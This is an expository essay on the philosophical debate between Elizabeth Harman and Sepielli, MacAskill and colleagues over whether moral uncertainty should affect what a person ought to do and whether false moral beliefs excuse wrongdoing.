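# Elizabeth Harman against MacAskill, Ord and Sepielli on Acting under Moral Uncertainty

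## What are the two sides arguing about, and what does hedging recommend?

Moral uncertainty means being unsure which moral claims are true, rather than being unsure about the facts of one's situation. Philosophers disagree about whether it should affect what a person does. On one view, she should weigh the moral outlooks she finds credible by how likely she thinks each is to be true and how much is at stake if it is. On the opposing view, her moral doubts are usually irrelevant, and what she should do depends on what morality in fact requires and on her non-moral beliefs.

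The exchange spans four texts. Andrew Sepielli set out a rule for weighing moral views against one another in *What to do when you don't know what to do* (2009). Elizabeth Harman, who cites that paper as 2008, argued in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015) that the search for such a rule starts from a mistake. She called her target Uncertaintism, the view that an agent's credences in moral claims (her degrees of belief in them, from 0 to 1) bear crucially on how she should act. She called her own view Actualism. Sepielli replied in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* (2017), and William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord then defended weighing moral views in a book, *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Catholic theologians had argued over similar problems from the sixteenth century on, but MacAskill and colleagues counted only one earlier modern book and fewer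 than twenty modern articles that treat the subject at length.

### Two kinds of doubt and two kinds of "ought"

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate moral uncertainty with Alice, who has £20. She can eat at a pleasant restaurant, or she can pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do either way, but she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers, so she doesn't know whether she may have the meal. In *Does MITE Make Right?*, a critique of hedging, Brian Hedden describes someone whose uncertainty is non-moral. She wants to help a friend with a headache and knows that poisoning the friend would be wrong, but she can't tell whether the pills in her hand are painkillers or rat poison.

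Everyone in the dispute agrees that non-moral beliefs matter, and Harman uses the case of Anne to show how. Anne's husband is dying, and she gives him what she has every reason to believe is the cure, but it is poison. The objective ought depends on how things really are, so Anne did not do what she objectively ought to have done. The subjective ought depends on someone's state of mind, usually the agent's own beliefs and credences. Anne believed she was giving her husband the cure, so she did what she subjectively ought to have done. Both verdicts are true, and they don't conflict because they involve different senses of "ought".

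The two sides disagree about whether what a person subjectively ought to do depends on her moral beliefs as well as her other beliefs. Sepielli thinks it does, and in *Should You Look Before You Leap?* he explains that he wants a morality he can follow. Someone who can't tell which action will produce the greatest utility can't use an instruction to produce it, so utilitarians offer a subjective version, which is to maximize expected utility. An action with a 20% chance of yielding 5 units and an 80% chance of yielding 10 has an expected utility of 1 + 8 = 9, and a person can act on that figure without knowing how things will turn out. But she may also be unsure whether utilitarianism is true, and then she again doesn't know what to do. Sepielli thinks a further rule could help with uncertainty about morality much as expected utility helps with uncertainty about outcomes.

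### The case of B

Harman opens with the reasoning she means to reject. B is 90% sure that morality requires a certain act and that omitting it would be a minor wrong, and 10% sure that the act is gravely wrong. The argument for caution is that, even though B believes the act is a duty, a one-in-ten chance of doing something terrible is a lot to risk for the sake of a small duty, and that "I believed I had to" would be a poor thing to say to a victim afterwards. Homeowners reason the same way about fire insurance. They expect no fire, and they lose the premium if none comes, but buying the policy is still reasonable.

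Hedging means giving weight to a less likely moral view because more is at stake if it is true. The case of B gives no figures for how bad the two wrongs are, so for illustration we can rate the minor one 5 and the grave one 100.

| B's choice | The act is a duty (90%) | The act is gravely wrong (10%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Refrain | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |

Refraining has the lower expected wrongness, although B thinks it is probably the wrong choice. Because B is 90% sure of the duty, this holds whenever the grave wrong is more than nine times as bad as the minor one. If the wrongs were rated 40 and 5, the ratio would be only eight, and B should act, since acting would have an expected wrongness of 4 and refraining 4.5. The required ratio rises steeply with B's confidence. If B were 99% sure of the duty, the grave wrong would have to be more than 99 times as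 bad to justify refraining.

Harman takes the Uncertaintist's conclusion to be a subjective moral claim about what B ought to do given B's whole state of mind. It isn't advice on how B can best get what B wants, because if the argument is sound, a version of B who cares nothing for morality should be just as cautious. The same reasoning implies that someone completely certain of a false moral view should do what that view requires. Harman bases her main argument, which concerns blame, on this implication.

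### From one case to a rule

In 2009, Sepielli turned the sum into a general method based on "practical comparatives", claims that one action is better than another. To evaluate an action, the agent takes each ranking of the actions that she thinks possible and multiplies the probability she gives it by the value the action would have if that ranking were true. She adds these products to get the action's expected objective value, then compares the totals for the different actions. B gives probability 0.9 to the ranking with acting on top and 0.1 to the ranking with refraining on top.

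Hedden states the same idea for whole moral theories, and MacAskill and colleagues defend a version of it under the name of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. The choiceworthiness of an option is how strongly a moral theory favours it, on that theory's own scale. The rule is to choose the option with the highest average, weighting each theory by one's credence in it:

expected choiceworthiness of A = Σ (credence in theory T) × (choiceworthiness of A according to T)

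A simpler rule would be to act on whichever theory one finds most credible. Hedden gives the standard objection. Someone might be 51% confident that having an abortion would be slightly better than not having one, and 49% confident that it would be monstrous. Under the simpler rule, she should have the abortion, regardless of how serious a wrong she risks committing. Hedden doubts that anyone needs a rule for moral uncertainty at all, but he grants that if there must be a formal one, something like the weighted average is "the only game in town".

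### Foie gras and a single vial

MacAskill and colleagues give two reasons to think that moral credences matter. One is a case of dominance, where an option is better on some moral views and worse on none. Jane is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto, which she would enjoy equally. She thinks it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, but she also finds it plausible that it does. The risotto is better on the second view and no worse on the first. MacAskill and colleagues think Jane would be making some sort of mistake if she ordered the foie gras, whether or not eating it is in fact wrong. If so, there must be a norm that takes her moral doubts into account.

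The argument is attractive because it needs no numbers, but for the same reason it leaves open how to trade likelihood against stakes. Clean cases of dominance are also rarer than they look. MacAskill and colleagues deny that giving heavily to fight global poverty dominates keeping the money, even though everybody agrees that giving is permissible and some philosophers think that not giving is seriously wrong. Their reason is that most people have some credence in the view that spending the money on themselves or their families is the better choice, all things considered, so there is something to weigh on both sides.

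Their other motivation starts from the philosopher Frank Jackson's case of a doctor, Susan. Her patient has one of two conditions, equally likely as far as she can tell. Each condition has a drug that cures it completely but would kill a patient who had the other. A third drug almost completely cures either condition. Objectively, Susan ought to give the drug for the condition the patient really has. But guessing would be reckless, so subjectively she ought to give the third drug, even though she knows it isn't the best one.

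In "Susan and the Medicine II", Susan's doubt is moral. She has one vial and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. She knows how much welfare each use of the drug would produce, and she is certain that welfare should be added up. She gives equal credence to the view that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and the view that it counts the same as human welfare. The first two columns of figures below are from the book, and the rest are calculated from them.

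| Susan's choice | Human's welfare | Chimpanzee's welfare | Total if chimpanzees count for nothing | Total if they count fully | Expected choiceworthiness at 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the human | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 49 | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to the chimpanzee | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

At even odds, splitting the drug has the highest expected choiceworthiness by a wide margin, and it still ranks first at any credence in the chimpanzee's full moral value between about 2% and 96%. Yet splitting is slightly wrong on both views, so Susan is certain that some other option is morally better, though she can't say which. A rule to act on one of the theories she finds credible could never recommend splitting, because splitting isn't best on either theory. This is why MacAskill and colleagues use a separate term, "appropriate", for the option that a rational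 and morally conscientious person with the same beliefs and options would prefer.

They then imagine that Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, written after long reflection, explaining what she has come to think about chimpanzees. It seems obvious that she should buy it. But whichever view is true, buying the letter and then doing the right thing is worse than doing the right thing and keeping the $5. Someone who thinks the only "ought" here comes from the true moral view therefore has trouble explaining why she should buy the letter.

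None of this shows that the weighted average is the correct way to take moral doubt into account. MacAskill and colleagues argue for that by analogy with ordinary uncertainty, where expected value is the standard tool. One might object that moral truths are necessary truths, so there are no real chances to use in the calculation. They reply that whether the thousandth digit of π is a 7 is also a necessary matter, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is. This answers the objection from necessity but doesn't establish the whole analogy, because the bettor knows what a dollar is worth to her and is unsure only whether she will get it, whereas Susan is unsure what the outcomes are worth.

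Another, stronger example of theirs is Sophie, who is sure she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what it takes to be a person in the moral sense. If the two kinds of doubt should be treated differently, she may need to go to great lengths to find out which kind she has before deciding what to eat. They find that bizarre, and it is an awkward result for anyone who, like Harman, treats moral doubt differently from factual doubt.

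### The missing exchange rate

Susan's sums work because both of her theories value human welfare in the same way, and so share a unit. Most moral disagreements lack this common measure. In Harman's example, a person with some credence in utilitarianism and some in Kantianism could push someone in front of a train to stop it from hitting five others. Utilitarianism requires pushing, and Kantianism forbids it. To weigh the two options, the person would have to know how bad letting five die is by utilitarian standards compared with how bad killing one is by Kantian standards. Without that comparison, the person has no common scale of values to multiply the credences by.

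Hedden shows how much the recommendation can depend on how the theories' values are scaled against each other. Suppose someone is sure that happiness is what matters but unsure whether to rank worlds by total or average happiness. A policy would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness, which starts at x. On the total view, the policy gains 12 billion x minus 6 billion x, or 6 billion x. On the average view, it loses x/2. If she puts these figures into the formula unadjusted, she should back the policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view. Multiplying all the average view's values by some large constant would avoid that result without changing how that view ranks worlds. But neither theory determines which constant to use, and each choice only changes the population size at which one view starts to overwhelm the other.

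Defenders of hedging have tried to supply the missing rate. Sepielli suggested using a background ranking of other actions as a yardstick. Someone might think, for instance, that if eating meat is worse than abstaining, it is worse by as much as stealing a bicycle is worse than leaving it alone. This works best when the rival views agree on how bad the theft is. Ted Lockhart had earlier proposed treating every theory as having equal stakes in every situation. Hedden calls this arbitrary. It would also remove the reason for caution in B's case, because with two options and equal stakes, hedging always favors the more likely view. MacAskill and colleagues argue that comparisons between theories often make sense, and they offer a way to put theories on one scale when they don't.

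Harman allows that the puzzle may be interesting, but thinks that "nothing normatively important hangs" on solving it. The exchange rate matters only if people ought to act on a sum weighted by their moral credences, and she denies that they should. Her objection would therefore stand even if the puzzle were solved, and it also applies to Susan's vial, where the exchange rate is already given. On Harman's view, how people subjectively should act usually depends on their non-moral beliefs and on which morality is true. Their moral beliefs and credences matter only when they give them grounds for beliefs about their non-moral situation.

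## Does hedging excuse people who act on terrible moral beliefs?

Harman's main argument against Uncertaintism is that, if it is true, then being certain of a false moral view exculpates, meaning that it frees a person from blame for the wrong things the view requires. She holds that such certainty does not exculpate, and concludes that Uncertaintism is false.

Harman connects what people should do to whether they are to blame through the principle that a person is blameworthy for her behaviour only if she subjectively should not have acted as she did. Anne's case makes this principle attractive. She unknowingly poisoned her husband, but she did what she subjectively should have done, and it would be unfair to blame her. Now suppose someone is certain that morality requires him to kill an innocent person. If his moral credences determine what he subjectively should do, then he subjectively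 should kill, and by the principle he isn't to blame for killing.

Harman is discussing blame for the act itself. If Anne never looked at the bottle, she may be to blame for having brought the poisoning about, but Harman treats that as separate from blame for poisoning him. The argument also works only if the killer is certain he isn't acting wrongly. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that he is acting wrongly, and who knows he has a permissible alternative, can't defend himself by saying he didn't know.

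An Uncertaintist might object that a theory about uncertainty doesn't apply to people who are certain. In *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Culpability*, Geyer (2018) criticises Harman's argument but answers this objection. Suppose the killer is uncertain which of several moral views is right, but all of them are false and rank killing above his other options. Any rule for weighing these views will still favour killing.

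### Max and Gail

Harman argues mostly from cases and doesn't claim to prove that false moral views fail to excuse people. Max works for a Mafia family and is deeply convinced that loyalty obliges him to kill innocent people when the family's financial interests require it. After someone kills a member of Gail's gang, she believes she has a duty to take revenge by killing a member of a neighbouring gang who had nothing to do with the murder. Both would be ashamed to hold back. Harman thinks they are paradigm cases of blameworthy people, because knowing that they are killing innocent people is enough to make them blameworthy.

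Perhaps nobody could arrive at such views without being careless, either by failing to reflect or by dismissing arguments. Then Max would be to blame for his bad thinking, and for the deaths only because it led to them. Harman replies that this understates his guilt, since he knew what he was doing to his victims. She also denies that he must have been careless. We can imagine versions of Max and Gail who have thought about morality as much as most people do and taken seriously the arguments they heard. They know that others disagree, but think those people have fallen for a "wimpy" morality and forgotten the importance of looking after one's own.

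Harman's earlier paper, *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011), gives less shocking examples. One is a ruthless businessman who has discussed his methods at length with a disapproving brother and still thinks they are fine. Another is a 1950s father who saves for his sons' college education but not his daughter's. If honest reflection were an excuse, many people we ordinarily blame would be blameless.

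Anne's false belief excuses her, but Harman argues that this doesn't show that Max's excuses him. Anne didn't know that she was poisoning someone or that she was doing wrong, while Max is ignorant only that he is doing wrong. Anne's ignorance of the poison is enough to explain why she is blameless, so her case gives us no reason to think that ignorance of wrongdoing excuses anyone. This seems right, but there could be other arguments for excusing Max.

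### Caring about what matters

Harman bases these verdicts on an account of blame that she adapts from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. On this account, a person is blameworthy for acting wrongly if and only if she did so because she cared too little about the things that in fact matter morally, such as other people's lives. Philosophers call caring about these things caring *de re*, and wanting to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, caring *de dicto*. Max very much wants to do what is right, but he doesn't care enough about the people he kills. Anne's mistake about the medicine shows no lack of care for her husband.

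Harman grants that it would be odd to blame Max for the killing while treating his belief that he had to do it as blameless, so she blames him for both. Believing that an act is wrong because it kills an innocent person is one way of caring about innocent people, so Max's contrary belief is itself a failure to care. She thinks the act and the belief are blameworthy for similar reasons, not that he is to blame for the killing merely because he is to blame for the belief.

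Brian Weatherson's *Running Risks Morally* (2014) makes a related complaint about hedging, that caring about rightness as such is a kind of fetishism. A good person cares about helping the needy and keeping promises, but hedging seems to require caring about being in the right. MacAskill and colleagues consider this the strongest objection to their project and reply that a good agent cares about both. Someone who cared only about rightness would be deficient, but so would someone who didn't care at all whether her acts were right, since coming to see an act as wrong should lead her to care about whatever makes it wrong. Tarsney's *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017) extends the point to partial belief, so a person who suspects that animal suffering matters should come to care about it a little, for its own sake. This is a good answer to Weatherson, but it doesn't help Max, because Harman's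 complaint is about how little he cares for his victims, and he could care a great deal about rightness without caring any more about them.

### Bob and his daughter

Harman also describes an agent who is only partly convinced. Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, having already taught her twin brother. Lately he has been listening to a conservative speaker who holds that women should not drive and that teaching them to is gravely wrong. The speaker doesn't dispute any non-moral facts, and Bob still knows that women are not inherently worse drivers. He is 90% sure that he ought to teach Sue and 10% sure that the speaker is right.

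Bob has the same credences as B, so hedging again favours refusing. On the figures used for B, refusing has an expected wrongness of 4.5, while teaching Sue has an expected wrongness of 10. Harman thinks this is plainly the wrong answer. Bob would be treating his daughter worse than his son because she is female, and Sue could reasonably resent it, even if she knew that he refused only out of moral caution.

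She contrasts him with Bernard, a slaveholder in the early 1800s who has heard some abolitionist speeches. Bernard is 90% sure that he is required to beat slaves who disobey, and 10% sure that beating them is deeply wrong. Hedging gives the right answer here, and Harman suspects that cases like this account for much of Uncertaintism's appeal. But she thinks Bernard should refrain because he knows he would be beating captive people, and because doing that is wrong. These reasons would apply equally if he had no doubts. Bob and Bernard have the same credences, and hedging leads both of them to act on the view they find less likely. Bernard acts rightly as a result and Bob doesn't, because only Bernard's less likely view is true.

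As Harman acknowledges, Bob's case is not fully independent evidence. Anyone who thinks that being certain of a false moral view excuses acting on it will probably think that half-believing it can too. Still, the case makes Uncertaintism's problem seem less unusual, since Bob is a fairly ordinary father who mostly rejects his bad idea, rather than a fanatic.

### Doing one's best

MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone doesn't excuse anyone. Hitler would be to blame for the Holocaust even if he was certain it was right. But they think Susan, who splits her drug between a human and a chimpanzee, is different because she took account of all the empirical and moral evidence she had. Harman holds that false moral belief is itself a failure to care. MacAskill and colleagues answer that an agent who did her best to find out what makes acts wrong, and failed, "has done all we can expect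 from her". Success would have been better, but they don't think her failure makes her any less praiseworthy.

Susan, however, is an easy case, because she isn't certain of anything false and hedges to avoid a grave wrong. MacAskill and colleagues don't discuss the hard case, which is the version of Max who thought and listened a normal amount. They could say that a normal amount of thought falls short of one's best. But suppose Max did do his best, in a neighbourhood where everyone he had reason to trust believed in the Mafia code. They concede in a footnote that someone who tries as hard as she can might "fail miserably" because she has only very misleading evidence. By their standard, this Max has done all we can expect, so he is not to blame for his murders. They must therefore deny Harman's premise that false moral views don't excuse, at least when the believer has been diligent.

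A careless Max creates a different difficulty, because MacAskill and colleagues want to blame him. If what he ought to do depends on his actual credences, then he ought to kill, and by the linking principle he is blameless for killing. They could blame him only for his careless thinking, but Harman has already said that this understates his guilt. They could instead make the "ought" depend on the credences he should have had, an option they leave open. Or they could reject the linking principle, and with it the premise that Uncertaintism excuses him. Rejecting it fits one of their suggestions, that the "ought" of moral uncertainty concerns what it is rational for a morally conscientious person to do given her beliefs. A person might act rationally in that sense and still deserve blame. Harman would separately object that an "ought" with no bearing on blame is uninteresting.

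Harman argues that appealing to the credences people should have doesn't solve the problem of Max. She considers two revisions of Uncertaintism, one on which people should be guided only by their justified moral credences and another on which they should be guided by the credences they would be justified in having. Both imply that justified certainty in a false moral view excuses people who act on it. She rejects this implication, using the same killers as counterexamples. If a person can be justified in believing a false moral view at all, it is presumably because people he trusts told him it was true, and Max could have learned the Mafia code that way.

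It may seem unfair to blame someone for a justified belief. Harman offers the controversial example of a sister who has just enough evidence to justify believing that her brother committed a serious crime, but who owes him the benefit of the doubt. The example shows that a belief could be both justified and blameworthy. But the sister has a special duty to her brother, and she can meet it by suspending judgment. It is less clear what a diligent Max should have done differently. Harman herself thinks his belief wouldn't be justified, because ordinary people who know the non-moral facts about their wrong acts often have enough evidence that those acts are wrong. She says that this is controversial and doesn't defend it.

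In *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?* (2019), a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Moral Responsibility*, Harman responds to a "moderate" position that she attributes partly to an unpublished manuscript by MacAskill. On this position, a false moral belief excuses someone who acts on it if the belief is justified and the person made a reasonable effort to find the truth. She finds it odd to require justification only for moral mistakes, because honest mistakes about non-moral facts can excuse even when the resulting belief is unjustified. She also rejects the suggestion that the killers got an easy question wrong while other people are mistaken about hard ones. What seems easy depends on where and when a person lives, and we can imagine a Max for whom the truth would be hard to see.

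### Epistemic probabilities

Sepielli avoids excusing Bob by making rightness depend on epistemic probability rather than on Bob's credences. Epistemic probability is his term for the probability that a speaker states when expressing a credence. "There is a slight chance that it will rain" expresses a credence, while "I have a slight credence that it will rain" reports one, and either sentence could be true when the other is false. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella thinks about the chance of rain, not her own state of mind. Sepielli believes moral guidance works the same way. A conscientious person follows rules like "if there's a slight chance that P, do A", not rules like "if you have a slight credence in P, do A".

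So Bob's 10% credence doesn't make it right for him to refuse. What matters is how probable it is that the conservative view is true, and Sepielli puts this at "zero or thereabouts (I say, expressing my own credences)". Suppose that we use 0.1% in place of Bob's 10%. The expected wrongness of teaching Sue then falls from 10 to 0.1, and that of refusing rises from 4.5 to about 5, so Bob should teach her. (The "thereabouts" could still cause trouble. At 0.1%, hedging would again favour refusing if the conservative view made teaching more than 999 times as bad as breaking the promise.)

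In a way, this verdict merely reflects Sepielli's own moral opinions. The conservative speaker could accept the same theory, declare it very probable that teaching women to drive is gravely wrong, and conclude that Bob should refuse. Sepielli would reply that a claim about probability expresses a credence but isn't about that credence, so the two of them are disagreeing about Bob's situation and not just describing themselves. Harman is no better placed, because Actualism makes Bob's duty depend on the true morality, and anyone who applies it has to rely on their own opinion about what that is. If the conservative speaker were an Actualist, he would also say that Bob should refuse.

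Sepielli's theory has become hard to tell apart from Actualism. If the person judging Bob is certain of the true morality, the epistemic probabilities in the weighted average are 1 and 0, so both theories recommend whatever that morality requires given Bob's non-moral beliefs. They diverge only when the person judging is also unsure. Sepielli even grants, for the sake of argument, that subjective rightness doesn't depend in any interesting sense on the agent's moral credences. This is a large concession, because Harman defined Uncertaintism as the view that those credences matter. Sepielli's rule also does little to help Bob decide what to do. He thinks there is a 10% chance that teaching Sue is gravely wrong, so if he tries to follow the rule, he will refuse.

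Whether Harman's argument about justified beliefs applies to this theory depends on what epistemic probabilities are. MacAskill and colleagues cite Sepielli in support of using the credences that an agent ought to have. If Sepielli meant only that, the argument would apply directly, because if Max's upbringing justified his belief in the Mafia code, he ought to have a high credence in it. But Sepielli defines epistemic probabilities by what speakers express, regardless of Max's evidence. Someone who finds the code absurd will say that it has almost no chance of being true, however well supported it looked to Max, and will conclude that Max did not do what he should have done. Harman would need a case where the speaker shares the wrongdoer's doubts. Abortion would be such a case for many people, but they are also much less inclined to blame anyone who gets that issue wrong.

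Sepielli doesn't have a full theory of blame, but he suggests that moral credences excuse to the extent that they match the epistemic probabilities. He adds that believing a complicated theory that values pleasure, autonomy and so on might still excuse someone, even if a subtle inconsistency means the theory has no chance of being true, because the mistake comes from a lack of cleverness rather than from a failure of character like Bob's. This is close to Harman's idea that blame depends on what a person cares about.

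### Is Max a fair test?

Geyer argues that Harman's argument works only against a small group of views that nobody defends. An "ought" and a judgment of blame have to belong to the same domain before one can imply anything about the other, and Geyer thinks that theories of moral uncertainty are best understood as giving rational prescriptions and not moral ones. If so, Max may have done what was rational given his beliefs without being morally innocent. (Krister Bykvist suggested something similar in 2014, before writing the book with MacAskill and Ord.)

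Geyer also doubts that the cases of Max and Gail support Harman's view. Suppose that everyone around them, including the most thoughtful people they knew, believed that revenge killings and mob hits were justified. Geyer finds that the urge to blame them weakens considerably as such details are added, and concludes that readers blame Max because they suspect his belief isn't justified. Geyer's own example is Glinda, who holds a justified but mistaken view about abortion. Geyer expects us to find her blameless whether she wrongly thinks abortion is permissible or wrongly thinks it is impermissible.

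Tarsney rejects both of Harman's premises. He thinks she says too little to support the linking principle, since the norms for blaming people might be quite different from the norms for acting rationally. A utilitarian, for instance, may hold that we should blame people when doing so has good effects, which could include blaming someone who acted perfectly rationally on misleading evidence. He also thinks Max is a misleading example because the Mafia code is so repugnant that readers can't really accept the stipulation that Max reasoned well.

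To avoid this problem, Tarsney borrows a case from Samuel Kerstein. Colonel Mikavitch is a lifelong follower of Kant, and an invading army is trying to exterminate a minority in her country. Only she knows where several of the families are hiding, and she expects to reveal it under torture. After careful thought, she concludes that Kant's moral law permits her to kill herself to protect them, and she takes poison. Suppose that Kant's law is the true morality, that it forbids suicide even here, and that she made a subtle error in applying it. Tarsney plausibly thinks that her justified false belief at least reduces her blame.

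Tarsney adds that one case like Max can't establish that false moral beliefs never excuse. This is true, but Harman's argument against Uncertaintism doesn't depend on that claim. Uncertaintism and the linking principle together imply that certainty always excuses, so one person who is both certain and blameworthy would be enough to refute it. The colonel is a problem for the stronger claim Harman makes in 2019, that false moral beliefs never excuse.

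Harman accepts some uncomfortable results. She writes in a footnote that if abortion is wrong, then a doctor who performs abortions believing they are permissible is blameworthy. In the later chapter, she compares Kurt, who campaigns against same-sex marriage out of sincere conviction, with Louis, who knows the campaign is wrong but works for it because it pays well. She thinks Kurt is more blameworthy, because a gay man whose rights they both oppose can resent both the campaign and Kurt's low opinion of his relationship. She says that people who simply grew up with terrible moral views are unlucky to have become bad people, but are still blameworthy.

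Tarsney complains more generally that Harman relies on moral claims about blame to settle what people should do when they are unsure about morality. Strict consequentialists, who would say that Max is blameworthy only if blaming him does some good, needn't accept her starting point. But it is hard to see how anyone could discuss blame without making some judgments of this kind, and MacAskill and colleagues make one about Hitler.

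Harman also raises a difficulty for her own view in *When Is Failure to Realize Something Exculpatory?* (2017). She considers people who know that their acts have certain features but don't realize that those features make the acts wrong. Some of these people are blameless, and the principle she uses to explain why morally ignorant wrongdoers are blameworthy can't account for that. She doesn't think this should make us doubt her claims about blame, but says more work is needed to solve the puzzle.

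## Is there an “ought” that depends on one's moral beliefs, and does it matter?

According to Actualism, Harman's alternative to hedging, what a person subjectively should do usually depends only on the moral truth and her non-moral beliefs. Her moral beliefs also matter when they are evidence about her non-moral situation, but being justified is not enough to make them matter. The name refers to the morality that is actually true, as opposed to the moralities that people believe in.

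### Four decisions

Barbara, a police officer and a poor shot, has promised her superior that she will practise at the shooting range today. She is 90% sure that nobody is behind the targets, but has a 10% credence that a cleaner is there, whom she would very likely hit. Hedgers and Actualists agree that she shouldn't shoot. Hedgers think so because there is a 10% chance that she would do something seriously wrong, whereas Harman thinks so because there is a 10% chance that she would kill someone. Barbara also believes, as nearly anyone would, that killing a cleaner would be wrong, but on Harman's view that belief isn't what makes shooting too risky.

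The two views also agree on the verdict in the case of Bernard, the slaveholder with abolitionist doubts, and differ only in how they explain it.

Betsy's case illustrates the exception for moral beliefs that are evidence about something else. She can press a red button but doesn't know what it does. An advisor tells her that pressing it is 90% likely to be a minor duty and 10% likely to be gravely wrong. Betsy has sound moral views and knows that the advisor does too, so she can infer that there is about a 10% chance that the button kills or badly injures an innocent person, and a 90% chance that only something like a small promise is at stake. She is then in Barbara's position, and on both views she ought not to press it.

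Ben hears the same advice about a different button, which will deliver a bill to a state governor just before a deadline. He knows that the bill either sends aid to towns hit by a hurricane or legalizes gay marriage. He and his advisor both believe that the aid is good and that legalizing gay marriage would be gravely wrong, so he concludes from the advice that the bill is 90% likely to be the aid bill. Harman stipulates that both bills are good and that Ben is morally required to deliver whichever one it is. Hedging implies that Ben should not press the button, while Actualism implies that he should. The views disagree this time, as they did about Bob, who was half persuaded that women shouldn't drive, because the agent mistakenly fears that something is wrong.

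### Are they answering the same question?

Hedgers can reply that Harman is interested in a different "ought" from theirs. She illustrates this reply with John, whose teenage daughter wants the morning-after pill. John thinks that pill A is an aspirin and pill B is the morning-after pill, but he has them the wrong way round. He is also certain that it would be wrong to give her the morning-after pill. Suppose he is mistaken about that too. Objectively, he should give her pill A. Given only his non-moral beliefs, he should give her pill B. Given everything he believes, a hedger would say, he should give her neither. All three claims could be true at once, because each could use a different "ought".

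Harman denies this. She says that Actualism answers the hedgers' own question, which is how someone should act in light of her whole state of mind, moral beliefs included. An answer can take those beliefs into account without being determined by them. Mary, for instance, trusts a bad way of reasoning, which leads her to believe something that her evidence doesn't support. We can know that she considers the reasoning good and still say that she shouldn't believe its conclusion. Harman argues that if Mary's opinion of her reasoning doesn't settle what she should believe, Bob's opinion of women drivers needn't settle what he should do.

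A hedger might retreat to an "ought" that depends only on one's moral beliefs. Harman allows that we can talk this way. If Bob were to go by his moral credences, he should refuse to teach his daughter. But she compares this to a claim about Nora, who knows that scientists agree the earth is more than 6,000 years old and that someone called Tom denies it. If Nora were to go only by what Tom says, she should believe him. That is true, but nobody has any reason to care. Harman concludes that the hedgers' "ought" either depends on a person's whole state of mind, in which case hedgers are wrong about what it requires, or depends only on the person's moral beliefs, in which case it is uninteresting.

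However, Mary's case supports only a weaker claim than Actualism. Harman also discusses George, who reasons well to a conclusion and then hears from someone he respects that this kind of reasoning is bad, a claim to which he gives 10% credence. Plausibly, he should now be a little less confident in his conclusion, and Harman doesn't deny it. She answers that ethics may differ from the theory of knowledge here. But if George's doubts make some difference, the analogy shows only that people's opinions about what they should do don't settle the question by themselves, not that those opinions are usually irrelevant. Sepielli points out that one could reject Uncertaintism because of Mary without becoming an Actualist.

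### One's best try

Sepielli agrees that the "ought" in Nora's case is uninteresting. He adds a case in which a friend dares her to get a tattoo of the monster Cthulhu. If only the reasons in favour count, she ought to get it, and this "ought" is uninteresting too. He thinks both are uninteresting because each is based on an unimportant part of what Nora has to go on, whereas the probabilities of moral claims are important because of their role in deciding what to do.

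His argument is about trying. Suppose someone wants to do whatever she has most reason to do, but doesn't know which act that is. She can't choose an act under that description, though she might stumble on it. What she can choose is her best try at it, and a rule that weighs moral probabilities says which act that is. Actualism can't do this for her, because it makes the answer depend on the moral question she is stuck on. Sepielli also suspects that his critics weigh up moral views like everyone else when they face a hard choice themselves. (He thinks that a best try must be something the agent is certain about, which creates difficulties of its own.)

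Sepielli concedes more on the other half of the dilemma. Objective rightness is relative to all the facts, but it doesn't follow that whether two people may marry depends on their races. In the same way, an "ought" relative to all of someone's beliefs needn't depend on the moral ones. He divides subjective rightness into orders. First-order subjective rightness depends on non-moral probabilities and the true moral theory, which makes it much the same as Harman's "ought". Second-order subjective rightness depends on the probabilities of moral theories. When the two conflict, no action is most right overall, because there is no common measure for comparing them. Similarly, Mary's conclusion is irrational given her starting beliefs but rational given her view of what supports what, and Sepielli doesn't think there is a further fact about which matters more.

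He argues that this doesn't leave people stuck, because the two orders never conflict from the agent's own point of view. Someone who is certain of a moral theory thinks that both orders recommend the same act. Someone who is uncertain can't use the first order at all, so she moves up to the second. Only an onlooker with different moral opinions sees a conflict.

Sepielli claims that his view, unlike Actualism, can explain what is wrong with a person who concludes that an act is right and then fails to do it. Even if the act was in fact wrong, he argues, she isn't functioning well as an agent, and Harman can't account for that. He also finds it odd for Harman to let moral beliefs determine even an uninteresting "ought" if they have no bearing on what people ought to do overall. This objection seems weaker, because Harman can say what Bob would do if he went by his moral credences without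 giving those credences any authority.

By the end of the exchange, Harman and Sepielli both accept that there is an "ought" relative to moral probabilities, and Sepielli says their remaining disagreement is about whether it is interesting. He adds in a footnote that the "ought" relative to all of a person's beliefs, the one Harman cares about, doesn't interest him much. They want an "ought" for different purposes, so this is more than a difference of taste. Harman wants one that bears on how we judge people, while Sepielli wants one that people can use when deciding, and an "ought" could serve one of these purposes well and the other badly.

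### Second-level duties and conscientious people

MacAskill and colleagues argue that hedging must involve its own sense of "ought". Susan, the doctor with one vial and two dying patients, thinks she ought to split the drug, although both theories she takes seriously imply that splitting is wrong. If there were only one sense of "ought", her conclusion would contradict both theories and she would have to revise her credences in them, which she plainly doesn't have to do.

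They suggest two ways to understand this other sense. It could be a second-level moral "ought", which applies when people are unsure what they ought to do at the first level. In support, they say that we morally criticize people who know all the relevant facts and do what they think is very probably wrong when they have an option they know to be safe. Or it could be the "ought" of rationality. A conscientious person tries her best to find out what is right, prefers doing right to doing wrong, and minds serious wrongs more than minor ones. Ordinary decision theory then determines what it is rational for her to do, given those preferences and her credences. They develop this rational reading further, but they say that the rest of the book doesn't depend on it, and their term "appropriate" is neutral between the two.

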